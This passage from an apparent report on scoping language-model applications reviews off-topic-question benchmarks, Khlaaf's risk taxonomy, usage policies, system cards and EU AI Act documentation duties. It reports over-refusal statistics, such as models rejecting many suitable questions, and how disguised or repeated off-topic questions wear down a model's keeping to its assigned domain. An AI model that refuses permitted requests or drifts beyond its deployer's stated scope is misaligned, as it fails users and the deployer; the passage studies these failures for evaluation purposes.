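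| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. It hides differences that a buyer would care about. Qwen-3 and GPT-4o mini have almost the same score, but Qwen-3 answered most of the disguised questions, while GPT-4o mini refused about 35% of the suitable ones. For most companies, refusing that many customers with suitable questions would be worse than occasionally answering an off-topic one.

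These models all date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The best two already kept to their domains most of the time, so a stated domain looks realistic for an application.

The results also support testing each application separately. Llama-3.3 refused an average of 4.2% of disguised questions across all the assistants, but 68.9% as the personnel assistant. A developer who knew only the average would have greatly underestimated the personnel assistant, while testing only that assistant would have made the others seem much better than they were.

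Answering one off-topic question can make a model more likely to answer others. The researchers had each of five models, acting as the personnel assistant, answer a disguised off-topic question, then asked it more off-topic questions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for undisguised questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral still refused nearly all the undisguised questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. A test that starts a new conversation for each question would not detect these drops.

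One simple fix is to add a sentence after each question telling the model to go back to its instructions. When Lei and colleagues tried this, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of suitable ones. But the same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject 43% of suitable questions, up from 3%. Mistral's acceptance rate rose slightly in English but fell from 66.6% to 18.6% in Hindi. A developer who adds such a sentence has to repeat the tests in every supported language.

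A model's settings also affect how often it refuses off-topic questions. Qwen-3 models can answer directly or reason at length first. With reasoning switched on, the 32B version's refusal rate for undisguised off-topic questions fell from 96.5% to 37.9%, while the 30B version's rose from 81.9% to 99.5%. The 30B result contradicts the paper's description of reasoning as generally harmful here. A chatbot's domain statement should therefore record the model's settings as well as its name.

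A system can also screen messages before the main model answers them. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a chatbot for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. A language model first classifies each message as on-topic or off-topic. If the message is on-topic, the system searches the archive's documentation, and the chatbot has instructions to say when the passages it finds don't contain an answer. It needs these instructions because the documentation may not cover every on-topic question.

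The questions in *OffTopicEval* are mostly far from the assistants' work. A bank's customers are more likely to ask its assistant about tax than to ask it general-knowledge quiz questions, and tax is close enough to banking for a model to answer confidently. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tested a drug-discovery agent with ten out-of-scope questions that were closer to its domain, such as a request to design a metal-organic framework, a porous material built from metal and organic parts. The agent seldom recognised that the molecules were outside its scope, but the model that graded its answers rated those answers clear and relevant. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, but the results show why a grader has to score scope separately from clarity.

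Declining a request is sometimes the right result, and an evaluation has to count it as one. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the grader can record that a customer's problem had no solution within the rules and that the agent correctly said so. If the only possible results were "solved" and "failed", developers would have a reason to make their agents attempt every request.

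Staying on topic doesn't make an answer right. Lei and colleagues treat off-topic answers as a warning of costlier failures, and mention that Air Canada had to compensate a passenger because of its chatbot. But that chatbot had given a wrong answer about the airline's own fares, a subject customers were supposed to ask it about. The highway chatbot could likewise refuse every request for a poem and still wrongly tell an owner that the software works at night.

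The domain in which an agent is reliable is also different from the set of actions it is authorised to take. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests this by giving agents the same tasks with and without rules such as a ban on creating accounts.

### An operational design domain for the model itself

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report from the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that general-purpose models need operational design domains too. In Khlaaf's view, nobody can evaluate a general-purpose model's safety without one, because the model has too many applications and each has its own risks.

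The lists of roads and weather conditions used for vehicles are no help with a language model, so Khlaaf proposes a taxonomy with five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Health, law, education |
| Users and agents | Everyone with a role in the system | End users, people whose data it uses, human reviewers |
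| Vector | The part of the system where harm can arise or enter | Training data, sensors, user interface |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that a failure may harm more than others | Age, disability, language |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect | Data, computing power, money |

To use the taxonomy, a developer combines the categories into scenarios, identifies what could go wrong in each and rates how likely and severe each problem is. For a recruitment tool, one scenario might combine employment, job applicants as the people affected, training data and disability. The developer would then ask whether past hiring decisions in the data could lead the tool to reject disabled applicants.

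Listing domains such as "health" is useful for finding risks that a list of tasks would miss, but it doesn't tell a user which prompts the model can handle. "Health" includes a question about how long a cold lasts and a request for a newborn's drug dose. A model might answer the first correctly nearly every time and be dangerously unreliable on the second.

The scenarios also multiply quickly. Khlaaf lists 17 fields of application and 19 protected characteristics, which give 323 pairs. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% for every pair, a developer would need 300 trials per pair without a failure, or 96,900 in total. A computer could run these in a day, but experts would have to check the answers, and each pair would still include both easy and hard questions.

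The ratings are rough too. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a hazard that occurs "occasionally" has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Khlaaf accepts that estimating the probability of such failures is still an open problem.

Khlaaf requires a separate risk assessment for every intended use, even for a model used in many fields. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. The proposal is close to that of Mock and colleagues, except that every application developer would start from the same checklist, which would make their assessments easier to compare.

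### Listing bans and known weaknesses

Companies that sell general-purpose models usually publish a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do. They also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and weaknesses. A company can write both without predicting every good use.

A usage policy mostly covers what people are allowed to do with a model, so it is a poor guide to what the model does reliably. For example, in October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies barred people from using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. In January 2026, the company introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask questions about them, but said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

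These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because explaining a blood test is different from diagnosing a disease. But someone who uploads a blood test and asks whether to worry wants an answer about their own body, and may find it hard to see the line between an explanation and tailored advice. The ban and the disclaimer also omit how often the answers about blood tests are wrong, which is what that person most needs to know. Unlike a policy, a test of this use could measure that error rate.

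System cards contain more evidence, but much of it comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Mock and colleagues explain that researchers use benchmarks to compare general-purpose models on particular types of task because they can't test every possible input. A high score on medical exam questions is weak evidence of how well a model answers a patient who describes symptoms vaguely and doesn't mention a relevant drug.

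*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the University of California, Berkeley, calls for a lot of disclosure. It repeats a question from guidance by the US standards institute NIST about how far a developer has disclosed what a system is and is not for, how it was designed and what its limitations are. But it accepts that a developer's list of known weaknesses may leave out details that would help attackers, especially if auditors can see those details.

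Barrett and colleagues admit that working out everything a general-purpose model doesn't know is very difficult, but they want developers to document its limits clearly because it has so many potential uses. They ask developers to identify the uses and misuses they can reasonably foresee, or at least broad categories of them, and to decide which are unacceptable. They also include NIST's advice to review "off-label" use, a term from medicine for using a drug in a way the regulator hasn't approved.

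Even this approach tends to end up describing applications. Barrett and colleagues recommend describing each foreseeable use with an OECD classification system, and note that the OECD's only example of a general-purpose model, GPT-3, covers only one use of the model.

A developer who lists only bans and weaknesses has in effect chosen the permissive default, under which anything not excluded seems allowed. For a model with unlimited uses, that default covers a vast number of untested tasks. The developer can avoid this by stating that it makes no claim of accuracy for any use that lacks its own test results. That statement would be honest, but hard to reconcile with advertisements that invite people to ask the model anything.

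New uses will still appear after release. Gipiškis and colleagues describe monitoring publications, online forums and traffic to the model for uses the developer didn't expect. Their example is a language model found to give convincing medical advice, although nobody built it for that or checked whether the advice was accurate. Once many people use the model this way, listing the use as "untested" is no longer enough, and the developer should either test it or warn people when they ask medical questions.

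### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate documentation duties for developers of general-purpose models. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Annex XI lists what developers must record for the authorities, and Annex XII lists the information they must give to companies that build the model into their own products, so that those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations.

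Both annexes require documentation of the tasks the model is intended to perform, the kinds of AI system that can include it, the acceptable use policy, and the format of input and output. Annex XII adds the maximum input size, one of the few limits on a language model that software can check exactly.

Neither annex requires a list of tasks on which the model was tested and failed. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible risk to society as a whole, Annex XI also requires test results and the method used to identify limitations. But this information is for the authorities, and a company that builds a chatbot on the model can't count on receiving it.

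The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a form for this documentation. Under "intended uses", the developer can describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts. The recommended length is about 200 words, and the examples of intended uses include translation, programming assistance and customer support. A description at that level of detail does little to help the highway company decide whether the model can answer questions about towing a caravan.

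Documentation would be more useful if it divided the work according to what each organisation can measure. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that each organisation take on the risk-management tasks for which it has the best information and access. For the highway chatbot, the work might be divided as follows.

| Statement | Who can make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of a message | Model developer | It follows from the model's design |
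| Languages in which the model follows instructions less reliably | Model developer | One set of tests serves every customer |
| Changes to the model since the last version | Model developer | Customers can't see them |
| Share of wrong answers to owners' questions | Highway company | Only it has the questions and the manual |
| Questions that go to a person | Highway company | It knows which mistakes could cause a crash |

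If the model developer replaces the model on its servers without notice, the highway company no longer has evidence for the error rate it published, even though the chatbot's instructions and manual stay the same.
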